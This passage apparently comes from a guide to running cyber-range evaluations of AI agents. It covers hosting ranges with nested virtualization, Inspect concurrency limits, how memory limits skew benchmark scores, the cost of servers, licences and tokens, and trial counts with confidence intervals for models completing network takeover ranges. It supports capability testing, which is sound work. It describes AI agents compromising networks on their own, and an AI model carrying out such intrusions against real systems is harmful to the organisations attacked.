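An evaluator using the cloud could rent a separate machine for every host. This would avoid having to work out host density, but ten copies of the example range would require 200 rented machines, connected through the provider's networking. The usual alternative is to rent one large machine and run the whole range inside it.

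Most machines that cloud providers rent out are themselves virtual machines, so running virtual machines on them requires nested virtualization. This works well only if the provider exposes the processor's built-in support for hypervisors. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rent a whole physical server, which providers call bare metal.

Ghanem said in February 2025 that AISI had chosen bare metal, running the range's virtual machines in a hypervisor on large physical servers. The institute had considered running containers under Kubernetes, with extra tools to imitate firewalls between them, but that would still have made it difficult to include systems other than Linux or to monitor the network realistically. With a hypervisor, it can lay out the network as it likes and run unpatched software fairly safely.

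Amazon's cloud began letting customers run hypervisors inside virtual servers in February 2026, according to AWS re:Post's *Nested virtualization on virtual Amazon EC2 instances*. Until then, running a hypervisor there had effectively required a bare-metal server, according to The Stack's *AWS finally adds nested virtualisation*. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Nested Virtualization on EC2 Instances* (2026) reported that the feature initially covered three families of machines, C8i, M8i and R8i. By late 2026, AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* listed 18 families, at no extra charge.

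Google Cloud and Microsoft also allow nesting on some ordinary machines. None of Microsoft's ARM machines support it, according to a June 2025 statement in the company's *Nested virtualization on Azure*. Nashetty (2025), in *Create Azure burstable VM with nested virtualization*, says the B4s, a cheap size for light use, doesn't support it either.

| Provider | Ordinary machines that allow nesting | Machines that do not |
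|---|---|---|
| AWS | 18 families, including M7i, M8i, C8i and R8i | Families not on the list |
| Google Cloud | Intel machines other than E2, and AMD's N4D | E2, ARM, and AMD other than N4D |
| Microsoft | Dsv6, among others | ARM (as of June 2025) and B4s (as of July 2025) |

The choice of hypervisor also matters because AWS supports both KVM and Microsoft's Hyper-V inside its machines, while Google supports only KVM. Proxmox uses KVM for its virtual machines, so both providers permit it.

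Nashetty points out that Windows may list Hyper-V as enabled on a rented machine that cannot run a nested virtual machine, because Windows reports only that the feature is installed. Before designing a campaign around a particular machine size, an evaluator should start one small virtual machine on it, which takes a few minutes.

Nesting also slows the hosts. Google warns of a performance loss of 10% or more for work that depends on the processor, and possibly more for work that depends on disks or the network. AWS advises customers with demanding workloads to consider bare metal. A 10% slowdown is unlikely to affect a trial in which the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, but nesting also slows startup, when a Windows network reads heavily from disk.

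For Windows ranges, nesting's effect on security features may matter more. Some Windows protections, like the one AISI switched off on Zero Energy, run their own small hypervisor. A Windows host with such a protection has one level of nesting when it runs as a virtual machine on a physical server, and two on a rented virtual machine. AWS automatically disables Virtual Secure Mode, which Windows uses to protect stored passwords, on any rented Windows machine that has nesting turned on. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can get past these protections should check that the protections are running on the hosts the agent will attack.

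### Limits in Inspect

Inspect sets its own limits on how much runs at once, and the defaults are better suited to single-container tasks than to ranges. UK AISI's *Parallelism* describes three relevant limits.

The first, `max_sandboxes`, is the number of sandboxes that can run in parallel. For Docker, the default is twice the number of processors, or 128 on the example server. A sandbox is everything that Inspect creates for one trial, so 128 copies of a 20-host range would mean 2,560 containers with limits adding up to 1,280 GiB. The default will not prevent the server from being overloaded, so the evaluator needs to set the value to K by hand. If Inspect runs in a container with a limit of four processors, the default falls to eight and may be too low.

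All tasks that use the same type of sandbox share this limit, but each type has its own. If an evaluator runs container trials and virtual machine trials on the same server, Inspect does not add the two loads together.

Inspect's `max_subprocesses` setting limits how many local commands it runs at once, and the default is the number of processors. So ten agents working through Docker from a machine with four processors can run only four commands at a time by default. If four of them start long scans, the other six wait, and their ranges seem slow even though the servers are idle.

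Inspect normally bases `max_samples`, the number of trials in progress, on the number of connections it may open to the model. If `max_samples` is lower than K, part of the server stays unused. UK AISI recommends a higher value for tasks with sandboxes, because at any moment some agents are running commands and don't need the model. For campaigns too large for one machine, Inspect can divide the trials among several machines, each with its own log, and merge the logs afterwards.

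AISI warns that pushing containers up to or past their resource limits can make evaluations unstable or cause them to fail. By default, Inspect passes an expected error, such as a command timing out, to the model, which can try something else. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to the container, ends the trial, and Inspect records it as an error. An overloaded server can therefore lower an agent's score through timeouts without increasing the number of trials recorded as errors.

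Retries are another risk on a slow server. If the software behind a sandbox is unreliable, Inspect may repeat a timed-out command up to twice. The first attempt may already have taken effect, so a login with a wrong password could count two or three times towards locking the account. AISI lets users turn off retries for commands that are not safe to repeat.

### How memory limits changed scores in coding tests

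The AI company Anthropic measured how much such limits can affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by running commands in containers (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

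The cause was how Anthropic enforced the memory and processor figures that the benchmark recommends for each task. Its Kubernetes servers used each figure as both the reservation and the limit, so a brief rise in memory use was enough to kill a container. The service behind the leaderboard let containers briefly exceed the figures.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits (1x) to no limits, using the same Claude model, agent software and tasks each time.

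| Change in setting | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From 1x to 3x | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No change beyond noise (p = 0.40) |
| From 3x to no limit | Fell by a further 1.6 points, to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
| From 1x to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

A p-value of 0.40 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about 40% of such experiments. The scores may still have risen by up to two points. Anthropic's explanation is that most of the agents whose containers crashed at 1x would not have reached a correct solution anyway.

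Above 3x, fewer crashes can explain only part of the improvement, at most 1.6 points if every avoided error became a success. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python packages. Under a strict limit, this uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another.

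Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied, and did not rigorously test other companies' models. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, it ran 227 problems ten times each, with up to five times the baseline memory. Scores rose by only 1.54 points, which fits with those tasks needing less memory. Anthropic also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers responded more slowly when busy, but it did not measure this.

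These were coding tasks in containers, so applying the results to a range of virtual machines is an inference. The agent's own host is most like those containers, since an agent may install large tools there or start several scans at once. More memory on that host could let the agent succeed with methods that would otherwise fail, while more memory on the targets should mainly keep their services running.

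Faults on target hosts may disrupt an intrusion trial more than a coding task, because a long attack depends on many hosts for many hours. If each of 20 hosts has a 0.5% chance of failing during a trial, and the failures are independent, about 9.5% of trials will lose at least one host. Losing the domain controller can make the goal impossible, while losing a host that nothing on the agent's route depends on matters little.

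Anthropic recommends giving each task a resource reservation and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the reservation met this condition. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the resource settings are published and match.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted the method. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that did not affect the final results. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed its output limit. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, so the new resource settings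 may not explain all of the improvement.

Terminal-Bench counts a change in the agent's resources as a new major version, which means running the trials again. A range needs a similar rule, because doubling the memory of the agent's host between two models' trials changes the test.

### Finding a safe density

The division at the start of this section gives a first estimate of K. Measurements are needed to check whether trials behave the same at that density. Agent runs vary so much that ten trials would hide a moderate slowdown. A fixed script that carries out a known solution is a better test because it gives almost the same result every time on a healthy range and uses no tokens.

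1. Run the script about 20 times on a single copy, resetting it each time, with nothing else on the server. Record how long each step takes and any errors.
2. Start two copies together and run the script on both at the same time. Repeat until there are about 20 runs, then go on to three copies, four, and so on.
3. At each level, compare the errors and the slowest steps with the first set of runs. Also watch the server's free memory, its disk delays and the time that hosts spend waiting for a processor.
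4. Stop when a new kind of error appears or when the slowest steps clearly take longer, for example by more than 20%. Go back to the last level without a change.
5. Hold that level for the full length of a trial. Some problems, such as shrinking savings from shared memory, appear only after hours.

Timings usually give an earlier warning than errors. If 20 runs produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 runs without an error. But if a step that normally takes two seconds starts taking six, the change is visible after a few runs. AISI provides a command that searches Inspect's trace logs for commands that failed, timed out or never finished.

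A script follows one short route, while an agent may scan every host and start several programs at once. To allow for this, an evaluator can record the commands from an unusually busy practice trial and replay them on the other copies while the script runs on one. For a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route, a recorded successful attack can serve as the script. If no successful attack has been recorded yet, a fixed series of logins, file transfers and database queries across all the hosts will still reveal a slowdown.

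Slower trials can also cancel out the time that extra copies save. In the example of ten 8-hour trials, a third copy cuts the number of rounds from five to four, so it shortens the campaign only if each trial becomes less than 25% longer. If a slower range changes what the agent can achieve, the extra copy is not worth adding even when it saves time.

All the models in a comparison should run at the same density, on the same type of server. If one model ran with two copies per server and another with three, some of the difference between their scores might come from the servers. Along with the scores, the evaluator should publish the number of copies per server, the type of server, and each host's reserved memory and limit, which anyone repeating the campaign will need.

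## Pricing a campaign: servers, licences and model tokens

The cost of a campaign of N trials is roughly

C = F + N × (T + h × (S + L))

F is the cost of building the range, and T is the cost of tokens for one trial. Each trial occupies one copy of the range for h hours, including startup, checks and clean-up as well as the agent's run. S is the hourly price of servers for one copy, and L is the hourly price of its Windows and other licences. Idle servers, storage, logs and staff time are extra costs.

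F can exceed all the other costs. Two engineers working full-time for the five months that Zero Energy took, at an assumed $100 an hour each, would cost about $160,000. That is about $13,300 per attempt over the 12 attempts GPT-6.2 Astra made, or $160 per trial over a thousand trials. F is already spent once the range exists, so it matters when deciding whether to build a range but not when deciding whether to run one more trial.

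### What the tokens for one run cost

AISI has published costs for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range, based on the model developers' advertised prices. The run costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The Opus figure works out at $0.85 per million tokens. This is low for a leading model because most of the tokens are earlier parts of the transcript, sent again at every turn. Providers can store their processed version of the repeated part, called cached input, and charge much less for reading it again. If the transcript grows by 2,000 tokens per turn and the program condenses it after 75 turns, at 150,000 tokens, the model reads 5.7 million tokens over those turns, of which only 150,000 (2.6%) are new.

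An evaluator who ignores this will overestimate the cost many times over. The table shows three ways to price one run of 100 million tokens, assuming 97 million tokens of cached input at $0.50 per million, 2 million of new input at $5 per million and 1 million of output at $25 per million.

| Method | Cost of the run |
|---|---|
| Each kind of token at its own price | $83.50 |
| All input at the price of new input | $520 |
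| Every token at the output price | $2,500 |

The first result is close to AISI's $85, though it would be slightly higher with some providers, which charge extra for storing input in the cache. At $2,500 a run, the cost of the network would seem too small to matter.

Cached input expires, often within minutes. If an agent waits too long for a scan to finish, its next turn may be charged at full price for the whole transcript. At these prices, 150,000 tokens would cost $0.75 instead of $0.075 from the cache. Packing too many hosts onto a server slows commands down, so it can also increase the token bill.

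The $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro is less certain than the other figures. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models it tested, and it warns that real costs may vary. If another provider charged $0.30 per million input tokens, with no discount for cached input, the same run would cost about $30.

Evaluators may also host an open-weight model themselves, so nothing about the range leaves their machines. They then pay for graphics processors by the hour, however many tokens the model processes. If a suitable machine costs $25 an hour and can serve ten agents at once, ten 8-hour trials cost $200 if run together and $2,000 if run one after another.

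A low price per token doesn't guarantee an equally low price per result. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, a ratio of 45, compared with 71 for a 100-million-token run. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on average, but DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5, so its $1.19 run is cheap partly because it doesn't get as far.

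### What servers cost

The Google Cloud prices below come from its pages *General-purpose machine type family* and, for interruptible machines, *Spot VMs pricing*, both as of July 2026. The AWS prices come from two independent price trackers, DoiT's *AWS EC2 m7i.large* and Holori's *m7i.metal-24xl*. All prices exclude Windows licences and vary by region.

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Price per hour |
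|---|---|---|---|
| Google c4-standard-2 | 2 | 7 GiB | $0.097 |
| The same, interruptible | 2 | 7 GiB | $0.056 |
| The same, with a one-year commitment | 2 | 7 GiB | $0.061 |
| The same, with a three-year commitment | 2 | 7 GiB | $0.044 |
| AWS m7i.large | 2 | 8 GiB | $0.101 |
| Google c4-highmem-32 | 32 | 248 GiB | $2.09 |
| AWS m7i.metal-24xl (whole server) | 96 | 384 GiB | $4.84 |
| Google c4-standard-288-metal (whole server) | 288 | 1,080 GiB | $14.23 |

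Neither Google nor AWS charges extra for a whole server. Google charges the same price as for its largest virtual machine of the same type, and AWS charges the same per processor as for the small m7i.large. The disadvantage is having to rent so much capacity at once.

For the example range of 20 hosts with 4 GiB each, an 8-hour trial on 20 separate Google machines costs $15.50. By the previous section's method, a c4-highmem-32 has room for two copies of the range under nested virtualization, and costs $8.34 per trial if both are in use. This is cheaper because the separate machines come with 7 GiB each, while a hypervisor can give each host just 4 GiB. Google's whole server has memory for 13 copies and costs $8.76 per trial when full, $11.39 with ten copies and $114 with one.

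#### Paying for machines that do nothing

Providers charge for the time a machine runs. According to Google Cloud's *Virtual machines pricing*, a running machine costs the full price even when it is idle. A whole server left on from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday costs $911, more than the tokens for ten runs at $85 each. Twenty small machines left running for 30 days after a failed clean-up cost about $1,395.

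Google charges by the second after the first minute, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing* lists similar terms for Linux and Windows, so short waits cost little. Ten minutes of startup for the 20-host range costs about 32 cents.

Evaluators who expect a model on a particular date may want to reserve machines, because a large server may not be available at short notice. Google and AWS both charge the normal price for reserved machines even when they are unused. Reserving the whole Google server three days early would cost $1,025, which may be reasonable if the model is available for only a week or two.

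With a commitment, the customer promises to pay for one or three years in return for a lower price, but the provider doesn't hold a machine ready. Google's one-year price for C4 machines is 37% below the ordinary price, so it saves money only if the machines would otherwise run for more than 63% of the year, or about 230 days of continuous use for one whole server. The three-year price is 55% below the ordinary price and saves money above 45% use, provided the evaluator still needs that type of machine in the third year.

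#### Interruptible machines

Providers sell spare capacity at a discount on condition that they can take it back at any time. In July 2026, Google's interruptible price for the small machine was 42% below the ordinary price. The interruptible price had risen 15% in about two months, from $0.048 in May. Google's list of interruptible C4 machines does not include whole servers.

For the 20-host range, interruptible machines save $6.55 per 8-hour trial. An interruption halfway through wastes $42.50 of tokens at the Opus price and about $4.50 of server time. If the evaluators repeat every interrupted trial, the saving disappears once about 12% of attempts fail. Losing any one of the 20 machines could ruin a trial, so staying below 12% would require each machine's chance of interruption during the eight hours to be less than 0.7%. With tokens at $1.19 a run, interruptible machines remain cheaper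 until about 56% of attempts fail.

Even then, interruptible machines can distort the results. A trial that lasts twenty hours is more likely to lose a machine than one that lasts five. If some agents succeed only late in a run, discarding interrupted trials removes a larger share of those late successes than of early ones. Interruptible machines are a better choice for debugging a range, where an interruption delays an engineer by a few minutes.

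### Windows licences

AWS lets customers switch off some of a Windows machine's virtual processors, which saves $0.046 per processor per hour in licence fees. The licence for a two-processor Windows host therefore adds $0.092 an hour to the machine's $0.101, nearly doubling the price. Google Cloud's *Cost Estimate Summary* (2025) lists a four-processor machine at $97.84 a month and its Windows Server licence at another $134.32. That licence fee is also $0.046 per processor per hour.

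If 12 of the example's 20 hosts run Windows Server on AWS, an 8-hour trial costs $16.13 for the machines and $8.83 for the licences, or $24.96 in total. The Windows machines are often idle, so switching off half their processors, where the machine type allows it, could save up to $4.42 per trial.

Database software can cost much more than Windows. AWS charges $0.166 per processor-hour for Windows with the Standard edition of Microsoft's SQL Server and $0.421 with the Enterprise edition. A four-processor host running the Standard edition adds $5.31 in licence fees to an 8-hour trial. Microsoft's free Express edition is enough for many planted attack routes.

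These hourly licences cover Windows on the rented machine itself. If the evaluators rent a Linux machine and run Windows hosts inside it, they need separate licences for those hosts. Their cost can cancel the saving from packing several copies onto one server.

#### Licences per core

Microsoft sells Windows Server licences by the physical processor core, with a minimum of 16 cores per server. The Standard edition allows two Windows virtual machines once every core has a licence, and each further pair requires licensing all the cores again. The Datacenter edition allows any number of virtual machines.

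Two copies of the example range on a 32-core server have 24 Windows hosts. At assumed prices per 16 cores of $1,200 for Standard and $7,000 for Datacenter, licensing them would cost $28,800 for 12 complete sets of Standard licences or $14,000 for one set of Datacenter licences. At AWS's hourly rate, $14,000 would license the same hosts for about 6,300 hours, or nearly nine months of continuous use. Buying makes sense only for a range that runs most of the time or stays in use for years.

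Using bought licences in a cloud is more complicated. According to Google Cloud's archived 2022 page *Compute Engine*, customers can run Windows either with a licence included in the hourly price or with their own licences on a server that no other customer uses. In October 2019, Microsoft tightened its rules for such dedicated servers at the largest providers, including Amazon and Google, so newer licences may not be valid there. Written confirmation that the licences are valid is worth getting before designing a range around them.

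#### Desktop Windows and evaluation copies

Most employees' computers at real companies run desktop Windows, but Microsoft's terms generally do not allow it on shared servers at AWS or Google. Google's 2025 estimate for a "Virtual Windows Workstation" prices Windows Server as the operating system. Many range builders also use Windows Server for simulated employees' computers. An evaluator who needs Windows 11 can use their own hardware or Microsoft's cloud, with suitable user subscriptions.

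Evaluation copies of Windows are free, but the desktop version expires after 90 days and Windows Server after 180. Microsoft offers them for trying out its software, so a lawyer would need to judge whether a permanent testing programme can use them.

They also add labour costs, because someone has to rebuild or renew the range before they expire. If that takes an engineer two days at the assumed $100 an hour, it costs $1,600, which would pay for hourly Windows licences on 12 hosts for about 180 eight-hour trials. An evaluator who runs fewer trials than that between rebuilds would spend less by paying for the hourly licences.

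### When the network costs more than the model

At a round price of $0.10 per virtual machine per hour, 20 machines cost $16 for 8 hours. The machines account for 16% of the combined cost of machines and tokens if the tokens cost $85, 26% if they cost $46 and 93% if they cost $1.19. Google's price of $0.096866 brings the machine cost to $15.50 and changes these shares by less than one percentage point. The operating system and how densely the machines are packed onto hosts affect the shares more.

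| Network for one 8-hour trial | Cost | Share with Opus ($85) | Share with GLM-5.2 ($46) | Share with DeepSeek V4-Pro ($1.19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 small Google machines, no Windows | $15.50 | 15% | 25% | 93% |
| 20 small AWS machines, 12 with Windows | $24.96 | 23% | 35% | 95% |
| Two copies on one c4-highmem-32, before any Windows licences | $8.34 | 9% | 15% | 88% |
| Containers, ten copies on one c4-standard-32 | $1.27 | 1% | 3% | 52% |

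The last row is for a Google machine with 32 virtual processors and 120 GiB of memory, which costs $1.58 an hour, with 0.5 GiB allotted to each container.

With an expensive model, servers account for only about $15 of every $100 spent, so using full virtual machines adds little to the bill. The network costs more than the model only when the model is very cheap. In that case, moving from separate machines to a shared one cuts the combined cost of a trial from $16.69 to $9.53, and using containers cuts it to $2.46. A fixed budget then covers nearly seven times as many trials with containers as with separate machines, but the container network doesn't include Windows.

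These shares depend on the run lasting eight hours. The 20 small Google machines together cost $1.94 an hour, so the network costs more than $85 of tokens after about 44 hours, $46 of tokens after 24 hours and $1.19 of tokens after 37 minutes. A run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy would cost $83 in server time. A slow model or a provider's rate limits can therefore make the network a large expense even when tokens are expensive.

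DeepSeek V4-Pro's run might cost $30 with a provider that doesn't discount cached input, and the first row's 93% would then fall to 34%. Evaluators should check their own provider's price before redesigning a range to save on servers.

### What a larger token budget buys

The token limit affects the bill more than most choices about servers do, and it also affects the result. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on a set of private security tasks with much higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI gave the agents a tool for condensing their transcripts so they could keep working. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more than older ones.

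AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt, so every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

success at budget B ≈ success at budget A + g × log₂(B/A)

Here g is the gain per doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the illustrative example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. The table extends this example, assuming every run uses its whole budget at $0.85 per million tokens.

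| Token budget | Success rate | Token cost per run | Cost of each point gained since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 25% | $21.25 | |
| 50 million | 30% | $42.50 | $3.90 |
| 100 million | 35% | $85 | $7.90 |
| 200 million | 41% | $170 | $15.80 |

Each additional percentage point of success costs twice as much as it did one doubling earlier, and longer runs tie up the network for more time. The pattern must eventually end because success cannot exceed 100%. AISI says its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates.

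Actual bills were lower than the table suggests, probably because many runs ended well before the limit. With the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for easier tasks, up to $20 for most of the others and close to $100 for a few hard ones. Multiplying the maximum budget per trial by the number of trials gives the highest possible bill, which is useful for getting funds approved but may be far above the expected cost.

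The logarithmic rule describes an average over many tasks, but completing a single range can require a minimum number of tokens. In a later AISI study, no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. At the Opus price, $850 would buy either ten runs of 100 million tokens or forty of 25 million. The forty shorter runs would have produced no completions with any of the models in that study, and an evaluator might have concluded that the models could not complete the range at all. Newer models may need fewer tokens.

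The same study found that agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a human expert a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour and billions on tasks that take a week. At $0.85 per million tokens, a trial that uses a billion tokens costs $850, so tokens may again become the largest expense on ranges much longer than "The Last Ones", even as models get cheaper.

One long run can supply results for several smaller token budgets, because the log records how many tokens the agent had used by each step. Ten runs at 100 million tokens also show how many would have succeeded at 25 or 50 million, at no extra cost. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since it might plan differently with a smaller one. The Decoder reports that AISI now tests models at several budgets and treats a result as informative only once extra tokens no longer extend what the model can do.

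#### Cost per success

Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. This figure is high at very small token budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or are pursuing a hopeless route. AISI found this dip in its own data and suggests using it to choose a budget.

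Which costs to include depends on the purpose of the estimate. Suppose each run costs $1.19 for tokens and $15.50 for the network, and the model completes the range once in ten attempts. The evaluator then pays $167 per success. A criminal attacking a real company does not have to rent the company's computers, so an estimate of whether criminals could afford such attacks should use a figure closer to $12, the cost of the tokens alone.

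The budget with the lowest cost per success may also be too small for a safety test. An attacker who values a particular target may pay far more per success than the minimum, and a test limited to that budget would miss what the model can do with more tokens.

### Renting, owning or buying a hosted range

Before AI agents, people carried out the attacks, so there was no token bill and servers were usually the main running cost of a range. Scarbrough (2019), in *Container-Based Networks*, argued that even free software for running a range was costly to use because it ran on virtual machines and needed substantial hardware. He proposed containers so that small companies and individuals could afford a range. His comparison is a poor guide to today's prices, but his argument applies again when a model's tokens cost only a dollar or two.

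Scarbrough's design also ran its router containers with privileged access, which gave them direct control of parts of the server. This was less of a problem with human students, but an evaluator testing a capable AI agent would have to replace or isolate those containers, and the extra work should be counted in F.

Owning a server can be cheaper than renting if it stays busy. Suppose a server similar in size to Google's whole server costs $60,000, lasts three years, and needs $15,000 a year for power, space and maintenance. It then costs $35,000 a year, enough to rent Google's for about 2,460 hours, or 102 days of continuous use. The purchase price, lifespan and running costs are assumptions, and memory prices can change the purchase price considerably. Ownership also makes desktop Windows easier to license, avoids nested virtualization and keeps the range off shared hardware. But an evaluator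 who suddenly needs twice as many copies for two weeks cannot buy and install a second server in time.

Companies also sell ranges as a service. On its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security company SpecterOps claims to offer dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones on request, and as many simultaneous copies as AI evaluations need. It says it manages the hosting and backs it with a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about availability. In a statement on the page, AISI thanks SpecterOps for designing and building ranges that its research relies on. The statement supports the company's claim of expertise but doesn't address reliability or value for money. SpecterOps also says current models struggle with long attack chains, which is out of date for the two models that solved Zero Energy.

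SpecterOps gives no price, so a buyer has to ask for a quote and compare the cost of a hosted range with the cost of building one. With F at $160,000 and servers at $15.50 per trial, an evaluator's own range costs about $1,615 per trial before tokens over 100 trials, or about $175 over 1,000.

The quotation should state what a failed trial costs and whether the customer pays for copies that are starting, waiting or under repair. Service-level agreements typically refund part of the hosting fee after an outage, but the customer has still paid for the tokens. An evaluator buying a ready-made scenario needs to know who else has bought it, because a developer may have used it to train or test the model.

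### Costs that a simple budget leaves out

Discarded trials still cost money. If two of twelve attempts fail because of the servers, the true cost of a valid trial is the total bill divided by ten. Adding up only the logs of the valid trials gives a figure that is too low. The total should also include practice runs and trials that end in a model's refusal.

Storage costs little during a trial, but the charges add up if the disks are kept afterwards, even when the machines are stopped. Google's 2025 estimate includes $5 a month for a 50-GiB disk. At that rate, disks for 20 hosts cost about $1.10 for eight hours and $100 for a month. Keeping the disks from all ten copies of these hosts for later inspection costs $1,000 a month. The text log of a run takes up much less space, about 12 MB for three million new tokens if each message is stored only once. Recordings of network traffic can be far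 larger.

The table gives a fuller budget for ten 8-hour trials on the AWS version of the range, with 12 Windows hosts. It allows half an hour per trial for startup and checks, $15 for a model to read each transcript, two complete attempts that are discarded, and one person at $100 an hour who watches all ten trials at once.

| Item | Opus, $85 per run | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 per run |
|---|---|---|
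| Tokens for ten valid trials | $850 | $12 |
| Servers | $161 | $161 |
| Windows licences | $88 | $88 |
| Startup and checks | $16 | $16 |
| Disks during the trials | $11 | $11 |
| Scoring by another model | $150 | $150 |
| Discarded attempts | $220 | $52 |
| Watching the trials | $800 | $800 |
| Total | $2,296 | $1,290 |

Tokens, servers and licences alone come to about $1,100 with Opus and $262 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra items roughly double the Opus total and quintuple the DeepSeek total. Switching from Opus to DeepSeek cuts the token cost by 99% but the full total by only 44%.

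Watching the trials is the largest cost after tokens for Opus, and the largest for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Unlike the server bill, it depends heavily on how many trials run at once. Ten trials run one after another would need 80 hours of watching, at a cost of $8,000. If one person can safely follow only five trials, watching all ten at once would take two people and cost $1,600. An evaluator who requires live supervision can therefore save money as well as time by paying for enough memory to run trials in parallel.

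## Choosing how many trials to run

One valid completion is enough to show that a model can take over a range. Estimating how often it succeeds takes dozens of trials, and showing that it succeeds slightly more often than another model can take hundreds. Most published results on "The Last Ones" are each based on ten trials.

### What ten runs on "The Last Ones" establish

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, so Claude Opus 4.6, which also had ten runs, must have completed it in none of them. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave counts for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. Checkpoints are versions of a model that developers save during training, and they can perform differently. The last two counts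 in the table come from the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, which does not name the best model.

| Model | Reported | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
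| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Best model in the UK-US assessment | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The interval for that count is 3% to 56%, so the extra completion hardly changes the estimate.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 6.7% to 65.2%. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would complete three or more of ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65.2% would complete three or fewer just as rarely. Over many campaigns, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

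A common shortcut calculates the interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p and n trials. For 1 success in 10 trials, this gives −9% to 29%, but a success rate can't be negative. For 0 successes in 10, the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the model can never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 data points. Even with 100, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the CLT method and notes that Inspect's built-in `stderr()` function uses the same kind of standard error. But Miller is writing about benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of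 questions, where the approximation works much better. For ten runs on a range, evaluators should calculate the interval separately instead of relying on `stderr()`.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples. For 3 of 10, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%. The choice matters little here because both intervals cover about half of the possible rates.

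### Can the model do it at all?

If a model completes a range with probability p in each trial, its chance of at least one completion in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True success rate | Chance that ten trials all fail | Trials for a 95% chance of at least one completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, based on a single completed run. If the model's true completion rate is 10%, about a third of ten-run campaigns would have no completions, and with that result the agencies might have concluded the opposite.

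Low success rates matter because an attacker can often try again. Evaluators therefore need to decide, before the campaign, the lowest success rate that would concern them. If it is 10%, they should plan for 29 trials, because 29 failures out of 29 would rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. By the same one-sided standard, ten failures in ten trials would rule out only rates above 26%. The table of counts gives 31% because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions.

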